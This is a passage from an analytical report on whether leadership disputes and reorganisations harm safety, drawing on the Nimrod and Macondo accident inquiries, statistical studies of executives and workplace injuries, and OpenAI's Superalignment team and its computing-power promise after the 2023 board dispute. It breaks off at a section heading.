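Distraction is only a partial explanation. BAE Systems and QinetiQ were outside the DLO, and both did poor work. Everyone involved also tended to assume that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, an assumption that could have weakened the safety case even in a stable organisation. Bad safety cases also occurred outside the ministry. As Haddon-Cave noted in 2017, an earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard that railway safety cases were bureaucratic, dependent on consultants and poorly audited. Distraction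 better explains why the project team accepted the Nimrod safety case than why it was poor. A comparison with the other project teams, which went through the same upheaval, could test this, but chapter 13 does not include one.

### The 1998 warning and the start of the decline

In 1997 senior RAF officers asked the Inspectorate of Flight Safety to examine the Nimrod fleet. On 24 July 1998 its Nimrod Airworthiness Review Team reported low staffing, declining experience and failing morale. The force was trying to do as much as before with far fewer people and a smaller share of working aircraft. The team warned that resources were shrinking while demands were stable or growing, and called for "highly attentive" management to keep the fleet safe.

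Notes of a meeting that September dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The wording suggests that the concerns were discounted partly because junior personnel had raised them. Ten years later, when the inspectorate that had produced the warning no longer existed, Haddon-Cave heard many of the same complaints at RAF Kinloss.

The warning supports Haddon-Cave's account of what followed, but it also weakens the case for dating the decline from 1998, because the Nimrod team described a shortage of people and working aircraft that already existed about 20 months before the DLO opened. The Telos consultants at Texas City, by contrast, had warned about changes of leadership.

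Critics of the Review say the failures began a decade earlier. A web page, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, traces them to an RAF supply policy that officials developed in 1987 and issued in January 1988. According to the page, the policy ran down the airworthiness system to save money, and the Chief Engineer's organisation continued it through the 1990s despite regular warnings from internal audits. The page accuses Haddon-Cave of ignoring this evidence. It also partly defends Baber, arguing that his predecessors should have left him an up-to-date safety case and that he did more than they had by commissioning one.

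If the critics are right, the 1990s were not the high point for airworthiness that Haddon-Cave described. He based that description largely on witnesses' recollections. The page does not quote the policy or the audits, so on its own it is weak support for a date of 1987–88. But some of Haddon-Cave's evidence points to problems before 1998. He reported that the RAF had lost more than half its flight safety staff since a restructuring in 1996, and that cuts after the Cold War had left the ministry with a large backlog of unfunded commitments. He also described fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that alarmed no one. Most plausibly, the upheaval after 1998 worsened an existing weakness and removed some of the people best placed to notice it.

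### An imposed reorganisation

The Nimrod case is evidence about reorganisation and budget cuts rather than a power struggle. Cowan did say that the heads of the three services had strongly opposed the creation of the DLO. The Defence Secretary overruled them, and Haddon-Cave did not attribute the later failures to that dispute. Pledger accepted a target he had not chosen because, in his words, an officer in his position should "salute smartly and get on with it".

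The Nimrod case is therefore most relevant to disputes that end with new leaders abolishing safety posts or merging safety teams into larger departments. Even then the comparison is imperfect, because the ministry was cutting costs throughout those eight years, whereas an AI developer may reorganise while its budget is growing quickly. The case also cannot show whether a fight over control harms safety when no reorganisation follows, or whether staff who backed the losing side become afraid to speak.

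## The Macondo well: a disputed reorganisation before the 2010 blowout

Managers on BP's Macondo oil well in the Gulf of Mexico quarrelled openly about who could decide what, so this accident is closer to leadership conflict than Texas City or the Nimrod. But they were middle managers drilling a single well, and nobody was contesting control of BP. Two official investigations examined the quarrel. Lawyers on the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama created, wrote the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011). The offshore regulator, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement, published the *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011). Under an earlier name, the regulator had approved the well's permits.

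### The blowout

On 20 April 2010 the crew of the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon* was sealing the well so that the rig could move on. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton had pumped the cement that was supposed to keep oil and gas out. The cement failed. The crew tested the seal by lowering the pressure in the well to see whether anything leaked in. The readings indicated a leak, but supervisors from BP and Transocean accepted a mistaken explanation for them. The crew then continued replacing the drilling mud, whose weight held back the oil and gas, with seawater. They noticed the flow from the well at about 9.42 p.m., too late to prevent explosions on the rig. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed, did not seal the well. Eleven people died, and almost five million barrels of oil escaped over 87 days.

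### Who reported to whom

Until April 2010 BP organised its Gulf drilling staff by project, so the engineers and the operations staff for a well answered to the same manager. At the beginning of that month it split them into two departments:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Head of operations for the well | John Guide, reporting to Ian Little | John Guide, reporting to David Sims |
| Head of engineering for the well | David Sims, reporting to Ian Little | Gregg Walz, reporting to Jon Sprague |
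| Lowest manager in charge of both | Ian Little, wells manager | Pat O'Bryan, vice-president for drilling in the Gulf |

Walz had not worked on Macondo before March. When the well blew out, nine BP employees responsible for drilling it had been in their posts for less than six months, including O'Bryan, Sims, Sprague and Walz. Guide had kept his job but now worked for a former equal.

O'Bryan had replaced Kevin Lacy. According to Insurance Journal (2011), shareholders suing BP over its share price alleged that Lacy left in December 2009 because he thought the company was not committed enough to improving drilling safety. BP declined to comment. It had recruited Lacy in 2007 to improve and standardise its drilling policies, so if the allegation is true, the Gulf unit lost an advocate for safety four months before the blowout.

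### What the managers disputed

Guide and Sims were at odds before the reorganisation. On 8 March oil or gas entered the well, an event drillers call a kick, and the crew took at least 30 minutes to notice. Five days later Guide accused Sims of choosing a response without listening to the supervisors on the rig. Sims replied that they could not "fight about every decision". In another email, which he never sent, he wrote that Guide seemed to "love being the victim". Sims, who became Guide's boss within weeks of this exchange, later described his comments as coaching.

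Guide complained that the engineers kept changing the plan at the last minute. On 17 April he wrote to Sims that "paranoia from engineering leadership" was "driving chaos" and that the rig's supervisors felt they were "flying by the seat of our pants". He asked, "What is my authority?" and wrote that he did not know what he could and couldn't do now that BP had separated engineering from operations.

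Sims answered that he didn't think anything had changed, but that he or Sprague would get involved if Guide and Walz could not agree on an engineering matter. Guide later said this was exactly what concerned him. The confusion arose even though BP had a chart dividing responsibilities between the two departments.

Some of the changes Guide objected to were precautions, and he had just overruled one of them, so it would be a mistake to describe him as a defender of safety whom the reorganisation had sidelined.

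### The reorganisation beside the technical decisions

| Date (2010) | People and structure | The well |
|---|---|---|
| January | | BP plans to have this rig fit a part usually left to a cheaper rig, saving $2.2 million but complicating the final steps |
| March | Guide and Sims argue over the response to the kick | BP does not formally investigate the kick of 8 March |
| 31 March | | Engineers ask for 7–10 centralisers and settle for six |
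| Early April | The reorganisation takes effect | |
| 9 April | | The well loses drilling mud into fractured rock |
| 12 April | Guide approves a stand-in supervisor for the rig | A supervisor on the rig complains of being "in the dark" about the next steps |
| 14 April | | Engineers choose a small volume of cement, to avoid fracturing the rock again |
| 15–16 April | Guide asks Sims whether he is about to be fired | Walz orders 15 more centralisers and Guide cancels their use |
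| 17 April | Guide asks what authority he has | |
| 19 April | | The cement job goes ahead |
| 20 April | | The rig receives its final instructions that morning; supervisors misread the pressure test |

The timing of the risky decisions is weak evidence that they were connected to the reorganisation. Most came in the two weeks after it, but a crew cements and seals a well at the end of drilling, so decisions about cement would have fallen in those weeks anyway. A quarrel cannot explain the small volume of cement either, because Guide, Sims, Walz and Sprague all approved it in a formal review.

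The failure to investigate the March kick is a clearer example of responsibility being lost as it passed from one person to another. BP's rules required an investigation. Little was away in early March and had delegated his duties to Guide, who was supposed to ensure that the investigation happened. When Guide took leave after his father's death, Brett Cocales, an engineer, took over his responsibilities. These handovers resulted from absences rather than the reorganisation, which had not yet taken effect. Guide spoke informally to the crew, but the Bureau found no evidence of a formal investigation. All but one of the rig staff involved in detecting and responding to the March kick were on duty on 20 April.

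### Fifteen unused centralisers

Centralisers hold a steel pipe in the middle of the drilled hole so that cement can flow evenly around it. If the pipe lies to one side, channels of mud may remain in the cement, and gas can travel up them. BP's January plan implied at least 11 centralisers for the last section of pipe, but the supplier had only six of the preferred type in stock. The supplier could have made more within about ten days, but BP didn't ask it to.

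The decision then went back and forth in little more than a day:

1. On 15 April Halliburton's engineer ran a computer model with new data and warned that six centralisers would leave channels.
2. Guide was out of the office. Walz obtained Sims's agreement to fly 15 more to the rig.
3. On 16 April an engineer on the rig found that the new centralisers had separate collars to hold them in place. The collars were coming by boat and would arrive in time.
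4. Guide decided against using them. He argued that the collars could slip and jam the pipe on its way down, and added that installation would take ten hours.
5. Sims agreed with Guide. Walz also agreed, and apologised for ordering them.

Nobody asked Halliburton to model the final arrangement, and nobody consulted BP's cement specialist or the technician who had flown out with the equipment. Halliburton's engineer ran the model again anyway on 18 April, and it predicted a severe risk of gas flow. Walz discussed the warning about channels with Guide the next day, and they went ahead with six centralisers.

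Unclear authority could have contributed in two ways. Walz was new to the job and may have given in too easily to John Guide, a colleague who another engineer said "no one argues with". Once the two departments had separate heads, it was also less obvious who should follow up the later warning.

But Sims was in a position to decide. He had led the engineers until a few weeks earlier and was now Guide's superior, so he knew both sides of the work, and he approved both the order and its reversal. Guide also used his authority on 16 April, although he asked the next day what that authority was. A single manager over both departments might well have made the same choice. The shortage began with an earlier order, placed before the reorganisation took effect.

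Schedule and cost explain the choice at least as well. The rig cost BP about $533,000 a day, so ten hours of installation would have cost about $220,000 in rental alone. The well was at least 38 days late and had cost more than $142 million, compared with the $96 million originally planned. Guide's superior had praised him in 2009 for championing a culture in which "every dollar counts". But Guide's main argument was about jammed pipe, a real hazard, and BP staff almost uniformly denied feeling unusual pressure to hurry.

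The argument that cost pressure played a part rests partly on the National Commission's list of nine decisions that increased risk, seven of which it judged to have saved time. But the Commission chose the nine as examples of decisions that might have saved time, so the high proportion proves little. The Bureau found no explicit statement that anyone had knowingly traded safety for money.

Most plausibly, Guide rejected the centralisers out of fear of jamming the pipe and the habit of saving rig time, and the unsettled structure then made it easier for everyone to drop the question. How much the centralisers mattered is also uncertain, since neither investigation could establish exactly why the cement failed.

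### How firmly the investigators stated the link

The National Commission went further, stating that the reorganisation had "caused delays and distractions" and led to questions about authority. Sims acknowledged that Walz might have taken longer over engineering decisions while learning the job, and Guide said that decisions had been easier and faster under the old structure. The lawyers declined to judge whether the new structure was better or worse, but they criticised how BP had handled authority and accountability, which they said had clearly created confusion. They traced every technical failure to management, but they did not claim that the blowout would have been avoided without the reorganisation.

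The Bureau described the personal conflict in more detail and was more cautious about its effects. BP witnesses testified that the reorganisation had not affected their roles, but the investigators rejected this, citing emails and interviews from the time. They found no evidence that anyone had meaningfully dealt with Guide's performance or the unclear lines of authority before 20 April. But neither the conflict nor the reorganisation appears by name in their final list of causes.

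That list has three grades, from strongest to weakest: causes, contributing causes and possible contributing causes. BP's failure to document, assess and communicate changes in personnel and operations is listed as a possible contributing cause. Decisions that saved money or time without allowing for what might go wrong are listed as contributing causes. So is BP's failure to supervise and take responsibility for everything on the rig, although the examples given are mostly about equipment rather than managers. The regulator was thus more confident that cost and schedule had an effect than that poorly managed personnel changes did.

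One of those changes was fairly directly connected to the accident. Bob Kaluza, the stand-in whom Guide approved on 12 April, was one of the two BP supervisors who accepted the mistaken explanation of the pressure test. He had four years of deepwater experience but very little on this rig. Guide approved him without reading his performance evaluations, and BP did not formally assess the risk. Kaluza was needed because the regular supervisor had left for well-control training, not because of the reorganisation. Since the other BP supervisor accepted the same explanation, a stand-in who knew the rig better might not have changed the result.

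### BP's promises after Texas City

After the 2005 refinery explosion, BP developed a company-wide Operating Management System to make its handling of risk more consistent. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) calls the corporate system robust but concludes that Macondo did not benefit from it, because its introduction lagged behind the well's planning and drilling. BP's Gulf drilling unit issued its local version in November 2009, after drilling had begun.

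The system's first principle was leadership, and it expected managers to create "clear delegation and accountability". Five months later BP changed who was accountable at Macondo. After the blowout, one of the well's senior engineers told BP's investigators that he had no idea who was responsible for compliance with the company's drilling safety standards. Sims told them it was more a case of "we are all accountable". BP's rules also required a formal risk assessment of changes to organisation and personnel, but three of the five handover forms from the preceding months were incomplete, including the one for when O'Bryan replaced Lacy.

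Leaders depend on people below them to carry out their commitments, and at Macondo many of those people were new or unsure what their jobs covered. That is only part of the explanation, because BP had not changed what it rewarded. Guide's 2009 evaluation put safety first but measured it by recordable injuries, the measure that had misled executives about Texas City. For 2010, Sims listed delivering wells within their target times as the top priority for himself and Guide. Managers with those incentives might have neglected the new system even in a stable organisation.

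More attention from senior managers would not have been enough either. On 20 April O'Bryan, the lowest-ranking manager with authority over both engineering and operations, was on the rig with Sims for a VIP visit while the crew ran the pressure test. The supervisors did not ask either of them about the strange readings, and BP had no clear rule requiring them to seek a second opinion. When O'Bryan read Kaluza's explanation several days later, he replied with lines of question marks. The National Commission concluded that events would probably have turned out differently if he had heard it on the evening of 20 April.

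## What statistical studies say about leaders, turnover and injuries

Statistical studies, unlike accident reports, can include organisations where nothing went wrong. They give modest support to the idea that injuries and accidents are rarer at companies with both long-serving leaders and attentive shareholders. But researchers who examined changes of owner at nuclear plants and of chief executive at English hospitals found little sign that these changes do harm. Most of this research examines something related to leadership conflict, such as a chief executive's time in the job or a plant's change of owner, rather than conflict itself.

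### Why troubled companies distort the comparison

A company in trouble is more likely to dismiss its chief executive and to postpone repairs. Injuries could therefore be more common at companies with new leaders even if the change of leader did no harm.

Suppose 20 of 100 companies are in trouble and have 10 injuries a year per 100 workers, while the other 80 have five. Half of the troubled companies replace their chief executive, but only a tenth of the other companies do. The companies with new leaders would average 7.8 injuries per 100 workers and the rest 5.6, even though replacing the leader had no effect on injuries.

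Researchers usually adjust for profits and debts, but this may not be enough, because safety can also depend on how close a company is to its profit target. *Flying safe* (Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker, 2025) describes a study of US airlines by Madsen, who argued that an airline takes more risks when it is close to its target. A small cut in safety spending could then determine whether it meets the target, whereas an airline far above or below has less to gain from one. *Essays on Corporate Social Responsibility* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Caskey and Ozel found a similar pattern in workplace injuries. Companies that just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts had more injuries than companies that missed them or beat them easily.

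Stronger designs compare each organisation with itself over time or examine the effects of a disturbance that began outside it. The best studies below use one of these designs, but neither is foolproof.

### How long the chief executive has served

Singh and colleagues base their conclusion that a longer tenure can help on *Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives*, by Khadivar, Murphy and Walker (2024). *Flying safe*, a related analysis, covers 372 airlines in 70 countries from 1990 to 2016 but has data on directors and chief executives for only 107 of them. Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker related each airline's yearly accidents, excluding those caused by crime or wildlife, to conditions in the previous year.

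In the study's most complete model, doubling the chief executive's tenure was associated with about 17% fewer accidents. If tenure made no difference, chance would produce an estimate at least this large about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cut-off. The unadjusted difference was also small. Chief executives had served an average of 5.5 years in airline-years with an accident and 5.8 years in those without.

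Accidents could also shorten tenure, since chief executives can lose their jobs after a crash. The study uses the previous year's tenure, which a later accident can't affect, but an airline that has a run of accidents may keep replacing its leaders. Khadivar and colleagues report that they also controlled for permanent differences between airlines. However, their models still give an estimate for whether a country's law derives from English common law, which never changes and so should have been removed by those controls. The result may therefore partly reflect differences between well-run and badly run airlines.

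The same study links accidents to "succession", a variable that measures how many directors are close to retirement age, not actual turnover. Directors near retirement may monitor managers less carefully.

### How a chief executive's priorities reach the workforce

Tucker and Germain (2017), in *New Research*, summarise a study that Tucker co-wrote, which surveyed 229 senior managers, 1,398 supervisors and 2,714 employees at 54 organisations, mostly outside heavy industry. The study found that chief executives who put safety first affected injuries indirectly, by influencing senior managers, who influenced supervisors, who influenced employees.

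If this is right, the departure of a chief executive may change little at first, as long as the senior managers stay. A dispute that removes several of them at once would do more damage. The summary doesn't state how many injuries were prevented, and 54 organisations is a small sample for testing so many linked steps. A good safety record could also make managers at every level speak well of their leaders.

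An experiment can rule out that last possibility. Only one of the 80 studies that Singh and colleagues reviewed was a randomised trial. In it, Schwatka and colleagues trained small-business owners and senior leaders to look after workers' safety and health. Formal policies improved, but a year later employees had not noticed better safety leadership or a better safety climate. The researchers thought a year might have been too short. This is a reason to doubt that a safety policy announced after a leadership crisis at an AI developer will quickly change how people work.

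Other researchers have looked for the kinds of chief executive under whom injuries are rarer:

| Characteristic of the chief executive | Difference in recorded injuries or safety failures |
|---|---|
| Experience in several industries | 12.7% lower |
| Focus on avoiding losses | 16–18% lower |
| Focus on growth and gains | About 9% higher |
| Reputation for greed (a rise across the middle half of the sample) | 9.5% lower |

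The first result comes from *Leading safely* (Zhang, Molchanov and colleagues, 2025). The next two come from *Better safe than sorry* (Qian, Balaji and colleagues, 2024), a study of large US companies. Qian and colleagues blamed the heavier workloads that growth-minded leaders impose. The last result comes from O'Sullivan and colleagues, who suggested that greedy executives fear the damage an accident would do to their reputation.

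A leadership dispute can replace one type of leader with another, so these percentages would matter if they were reliable. All four results rely on the same injury records, which the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) collected from 2002 to 2011. When many researchers search one dataset for traits that predict injuries, some will find a pattern by chance, and journals are more likely to publish those who do. The four results are therefore weaker evidence than results from four separate datasets would be. It would also have been easy to reverse the explanation for the greed result if the data had shown the opposite.

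Wu and colleagues, whose work Singh and colleagues also reviewed, found that injuries were less common at companies whose chief executives had large pensions and other deferred pay, which lose value if the company later gets into trouble. This fits the Telos consultants' point that managers at Texas City saved money when the consequences might fall on their successors. Leaders' neglect of hazards that will outlast them could explain the finding, but so could a preference for deferred pay among cautious people.

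### Distracted shareholders

Zhang's study is about distraction among shareholders, not executives. When share prices in one industry soar or crash, large investment funds focus on that industry and watch their other holdings less. Zhang calculated how exposed each company's shareholders were to such price swings in unrelated industries, and compared this with injuries at the company's workplaces the following year.

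The advantage of this design is that injuries are unlikely to have caused the distraction, since a badly run warehouse cannot cause a crash in, say, oil shares. Studies of tenure cannot easily rule out this kind of reverse causation.

The main analysis used 20,854 of the full sample's 46,427 annual records from individual workplaces. A one-standard-deviation rise in distraction was associated with about 15% more injuries. An increase of that size would raise the average rate from 8.0 to 9.2 recorded injuries and illnesses a year per 100 full-time workers.

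The size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison. Multiplying each of Zhang's estimates by the same rise in distraction gives the following:

| Comparison | Extra injuries per 100 workers | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces in the same industry | 1.2 | 15% |
| Workplaces, allowing for permanent differences between companies | 0.7 | 9% |
| Whole companies in the same industry | 0.5 | 9% |
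| Whole companies, allowing for permanent differences between them | 0.3 | 5% |

The estimate for workplaces falls by two-fifths once Zhang controls for lasting differences in danger between companies. The lowest estimate, for whole companies, is only weakly significant. An effect of 5–9% seems more credible than 15%, because the higher figure probably includes differences unrelated to distraction.

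Zhang also found that an indirect measure of safety spending fell when shareholders were distracted. Companies generally don't publish what they spend on safety, so Zhang estimated how much each company would normally spend on sales, general and administrative costs, and treated any difference from that figure as a sign of safety spending. Those costs also include things like advertising and office salaries, so a fall could have little to do with safety. The evidence that distraction goes with more injuries is much better than the evidence that lower safety spending is the reason.

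Zhang found that the association was significant only at companies where the chief executive also chaired the board. An independent chair may notice problems that shareholders miss. This seems to conflict with research by Haga and colleagues, also in the RAND review by Singh and colleagues, which found fewer injuries under chief executives with strong formal authority, but more under founders and owners. Formal authority may help a leader carry out a safety policy but do harm when nobody is checking that leader's decisions. If so, the effect of a boardroom dispute on safety would depend partly on whether the board can and will still challenge the chief executive afterwards.

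### New owners

Around 2000, public utilities sold about half of America's nuclear reactors to independent power producers, which had to compete on price. A sale usually puts new people in charge, and critics often expect them to cut corners on safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change at unsold reactors to test whether the sales made it worse.

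Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and the earlier comparison of Norwegian petroleum workers was a rough version of it. The method removes the effects of nationwide trends and of any permanent differences between the two groups. It fails if the sold reactors would have diverged from the others even without the sale.

Hausman found that safety had, if anything, improved. Sudden unplanned changes in reactor power, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator and workers' exposure to radiation all fell relative to the unsold reactors, though the estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. Her explanation was that a reactor in a competitive market loses a lot of money whenever it stops, so its owner has a strong reason to prevent the faults that stop it. She added that this depends on a regulator with the power to close unsafe plants, and that it might not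 hold for a plant about to shut for good.

In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai reanalysed unplanned emergency shutdowns after correcting what they saw as errors in the data and methods. They found a much smaller improvement, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only the years before 2008. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The two sides disagree about whether the sales made reactors safer. Neither found that the sales made reactors more dangerous, although a small deterioration could go undetected because these events are so rare.

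The lesson for AI developers is limited because a fault that stops a reactor immediately costs its owner money, while an AI model with a dangerous weakness can keep earning money until someone exploits that weakness. A new leader who wants to protect revenue might therefore improve safety at a reactor but neglect it at an AI developer.

Private equity buyouts are another test of how new ownership affects safety. Zhang, Molchanov and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw as evidence that buyouts improve workplace safety, even though a buyout replaces scattered shareholders with one owner, who often borrows heavily and wants quick results. Buyout firms may pick companies that were already about to improve, but the finding still counts against the view that upheaval in ownership is generally bad for safety.

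It is also consistent with Zhang's results on distraction. A new owner with most of its money in a few companies has good reason to watch them closely, unlike a fund with small stakes in hundreds. Liang and colleagues, whom Zhang cites, found that a stock market listing also improved workers' well-being, and thought the reason was scrutiny from regulators and the media. Buyouts and listings change a company's ownership in opposite ways, but closer oversight may explain the improvements after both. This explanation is speculative, but it fits both results better than one based on stability.

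### Chief executives of English hospitals

The clearest null result comes from England's National Health Service. In *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector*, Janke, Propper and Sadun (2018) tested whether individual chief executives made a difference to the performance of large public hospitals. As one of their methods, they studied executives who had moved between hospitals, which allowed them to separate an executive's effect from the hospital's. An unusually good chief executive should improve performance at each hospital he or she joins.

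Janke and colleagues examined hospitals' staffing and other inputs, day-to-day operations and patients' clinical outcomes. They found little evidence that individual chief executives affected these measures, although the hospitals paid some executives much more than others, as if they expected better results from them. Writing for VoxEU, the researchers suggested that executives may have concentrated on political targets, or that a large hospital is too complex for one person to change. They also doubted the value of moving "turnaround" executives from one struggling hospital to the next.

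This finding seriously challenges any theory in which the person at the top determines safety, because if good chief executives have little effect on a hospital, losing one should not matter much either. It is weaker evidence against the theory that conflict does harm. The method measures lasting differences between individuals, so it could miss a few months of confusion after every change of leader. The evidence also comes from public hospitals, which have a continuing duty to treat patients. No such duty protects safety teams at an AI developer, where one executive may be able to reassign their staff or computing power within weeks.

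### Forced departures and the length of disruption

None of the studies above separates forced departures from planned ones, the comparison most relevant to leadership conflict. Khadivar and colleagues measured years in the job, Janke and colleagues compared individuals, and Hausman studied sales. An executive's retirement announced a year ahead and an overnight dismissal by the board would look the same in most of this research.

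A better study would sort departures by cause and follow each organisation for perhaps two years before and after. Planned retirements would show the ordinary effect of a handover. Any further decline after dismissals could come from the conflict or from the trouble that led to the dismissal. Sudden deaths would help to separate these two causes, since they remove a leader without warning and usually for reasons unrelated to the organisation's performance.

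There is almost as little evidence about how long disruption lasts. Zhang measured injuries only in the following year. The best clue is an older study of deregulation in US aviation, US railways and British nuclear power, described in edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*. The researchers found no widespread lapses in safety, and the long-term records of the airlines and railways improved. But they warned that rapid change could create safety problems during the transition, and that managers needed to handle reorganisation, staff cuts and financial pressure carefully.

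A temporary decline in safety followed by recovery would explain why studies that average over many years find little harm. It would also fit the Norwegian survey, which found lower safety ratings among workers who had been through a reorganisation or staff cuts in the previous year. A refinery may be able to tolerate a bad year if nothing goes wrong, but an AI developer may train and release several models in that time, and it cannot recall a model once it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the model).

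### From injuries to catastrophes

Most of these researchers counted injuries because injuries are common enough to analyse. A company with 5,000 workers and the average injury rate in Zhang's sample would record about 400 injuries a year, so a 15% increase would mean 60 more. Airline accidents are closer to the disasters that process safety is meant to prevent, but the airlines in *Flying safe* averaged only 0.038 accidents a year each. A hundred such airlines would have about four accidents a year in total, and a 15% increase would add less than one.

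Researchers therefore have the most data on injuries, but injuries are the least relevant outcome here because their rates can mislead about the risk of catastrophe, as they did at Texas City. Hausman counted reactor shutdowns, a reasonable compromise because they happen more often than meltdowns and involve the same equipment. But she had to assume that shutdowns rise and fall with the risk of catastrophe, because nobody can measure that risk directly.

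Injury rates are even less informative at an AI developer, where staff work mostly at desks. They would reveal almost nothing about whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The behaviour behind the injuries in these studies, such as cutting costs to meet a target or neglecting hazards when nobody is watching, may also occur at AI developers. But injury data cannot show whether those habits also lead to less testing of AI models.

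## OpenAI after the November 2023 board dispute

OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on how to control future AI systems more capable than people. It closed in May 2024, six months after the board dismissed Sam Altman and he returned as chief executive. The team had lost its most powerful supporter in the dispute, and it always received far less computing power than OpenAI had announced for its field. The dispute probably made it harder for the team to get chips. But the shortage almost certainly began earlier, and outsiders can't tell how much worse it became, because OpenAI has not published what it allocated each quarter.

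### Altman's dismissal and return

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled the company that sold ChatGPT. Three of its six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, were independent. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the independent directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Brockman then resigned in solidarity.

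By Monday afternoon, more than 95% of employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman and Brockman returned, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Microsoft, a major investor, was preparing a new research division for the two men to run. Sutskever apologised that day and said he wanted them back. Chief technology officer Mira Murati, who had briefly replaced Altman, later testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

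Altman returned as chief executive within days. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. Sutskever remained an employee until May 2024 but never returned to work. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told a court in 2026 she had worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience", the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported. If she was right, the dispute reduced safety expertise on the board, the only body that could dismiss the chief executive.

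### The Superalignment team

OpenAI had announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, four months before the dispute, to work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. OpenAI's existing alignment methods relied on people to judge a model's behaviour, and the company expected these methods to fail once models became much smarter than people. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then scale up its work with vast amounts of computing power, so the plan could not succeed without chips.

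Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligent AI. Leike called this "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, interviewed about six people familiar with the team's work and reported that it never came close to that share. OpenAI reviewed its allocation of computing power every quarter, and the team received far less than 20% in these reviews. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute. OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions.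 McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

The team still produced some research. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, a stand-in for people controlling a system smarter than themselves. But one source said the shortage of chips had held back its more ambitious ideas.

OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was closing the team and reassigning them within the company. At least six safety researchers from other teams had also left in the preceding months. According to Piedmont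 Exedra, Campbell testified that the closure came at the end of 2024, when OpenAI also dissolved her own team, but Kahn's article from May is more reliable on this date.

The reassignment may have barely changed the number of people doing safety work at OpenAI, since some of the 25 could have continued similar research elsewhere in the company. But the 25 no longer had a shared budget or a leader whose main job was to argue for their research.

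### Why the promise was hard to check

OpenAI's announcement did not say how much computing power the company had secured by July 2023, so outsiders could not calculate a fifth of it. The announcement also gave no timetable. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told even the team whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

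The words "secured to date" limited the promise to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but they were easy to overlook. A year later, five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) wrote to Altman and asked whether OpenAI would still dedicate 20% "of its computing resources" to safety research, which sounds like a share of everything the company had.

For a fast-growing company the difference is enormous. Suppose that OpenAI had 100 units of computing power to use in the first year and that its total doubled every year. These numbers are hypothetical. The table shows how many units alignment research would receive under four readings of the promise, with its share of that year's total in brackets:

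| Year | OpenAI's total | 20% of each year's total | 20 units a year | 5 units a year | 2 units a year, then 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) | 2 (2%) |
| 2 | 200 | 40 (20%) | 20 (10%) | 5 (2.5%) | 2 (1%) |
| 3 | 400 | 80 (20%) | 20 (5%) | 5 (1.3%) | 2 (0.5%) |
| 4 | 800 | 160 (20%) | 20 (2.5%) | 5 (0.6%) | 14 (1.8%) |
| All four | 1,500 | 300 (20%) | 80 (5.3%) | 20 (1.3%) | 20 (1.3%) |

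If the promise meant a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power over the four years, the researchers would get 300 units, 15 times as many as under the two least generous readings. The words "secured to date" plausibly support at most a steady 20 units a year, which would be only 2.5% of the total by the fourth year. The researchers would then have as many chips as when they started, while the rest of the company could be building models with many times more computing power. Safety investment could therefore fall relative to the risk even if OpenAI kept its promise in full.

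If OpenAI planned to deliver most of the computing power in the fourth year, nobody could prove before July 2027 that it had broken the promise, and the team's small budgets in its first ten months would be consistent with that plan. But OpenAI would presumably have told the researchers about such a plan, because they needed to design experiments, and it would have had good reason to keep the team together until the computing power arrived.

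It was also unclear what work counted towards the 20%. OpenAI had promised the computing power for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and expected many teams to contribute, so strictly it had not promised all of it to the Superalignment team. However, the announcement described the new team's work as additional to existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer. In August 2024 Altman described the promise more broadly, as at least 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company", according to NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). OpenAI could apparently then count safety tests of its current products too.

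The senators had asked OpenAI to state the percentage it was actually using only if it did not plan to honour the promise. OpenAI replied that it would continue to honour it, so it did not have to give a percentage.

### How much the dispute contributed

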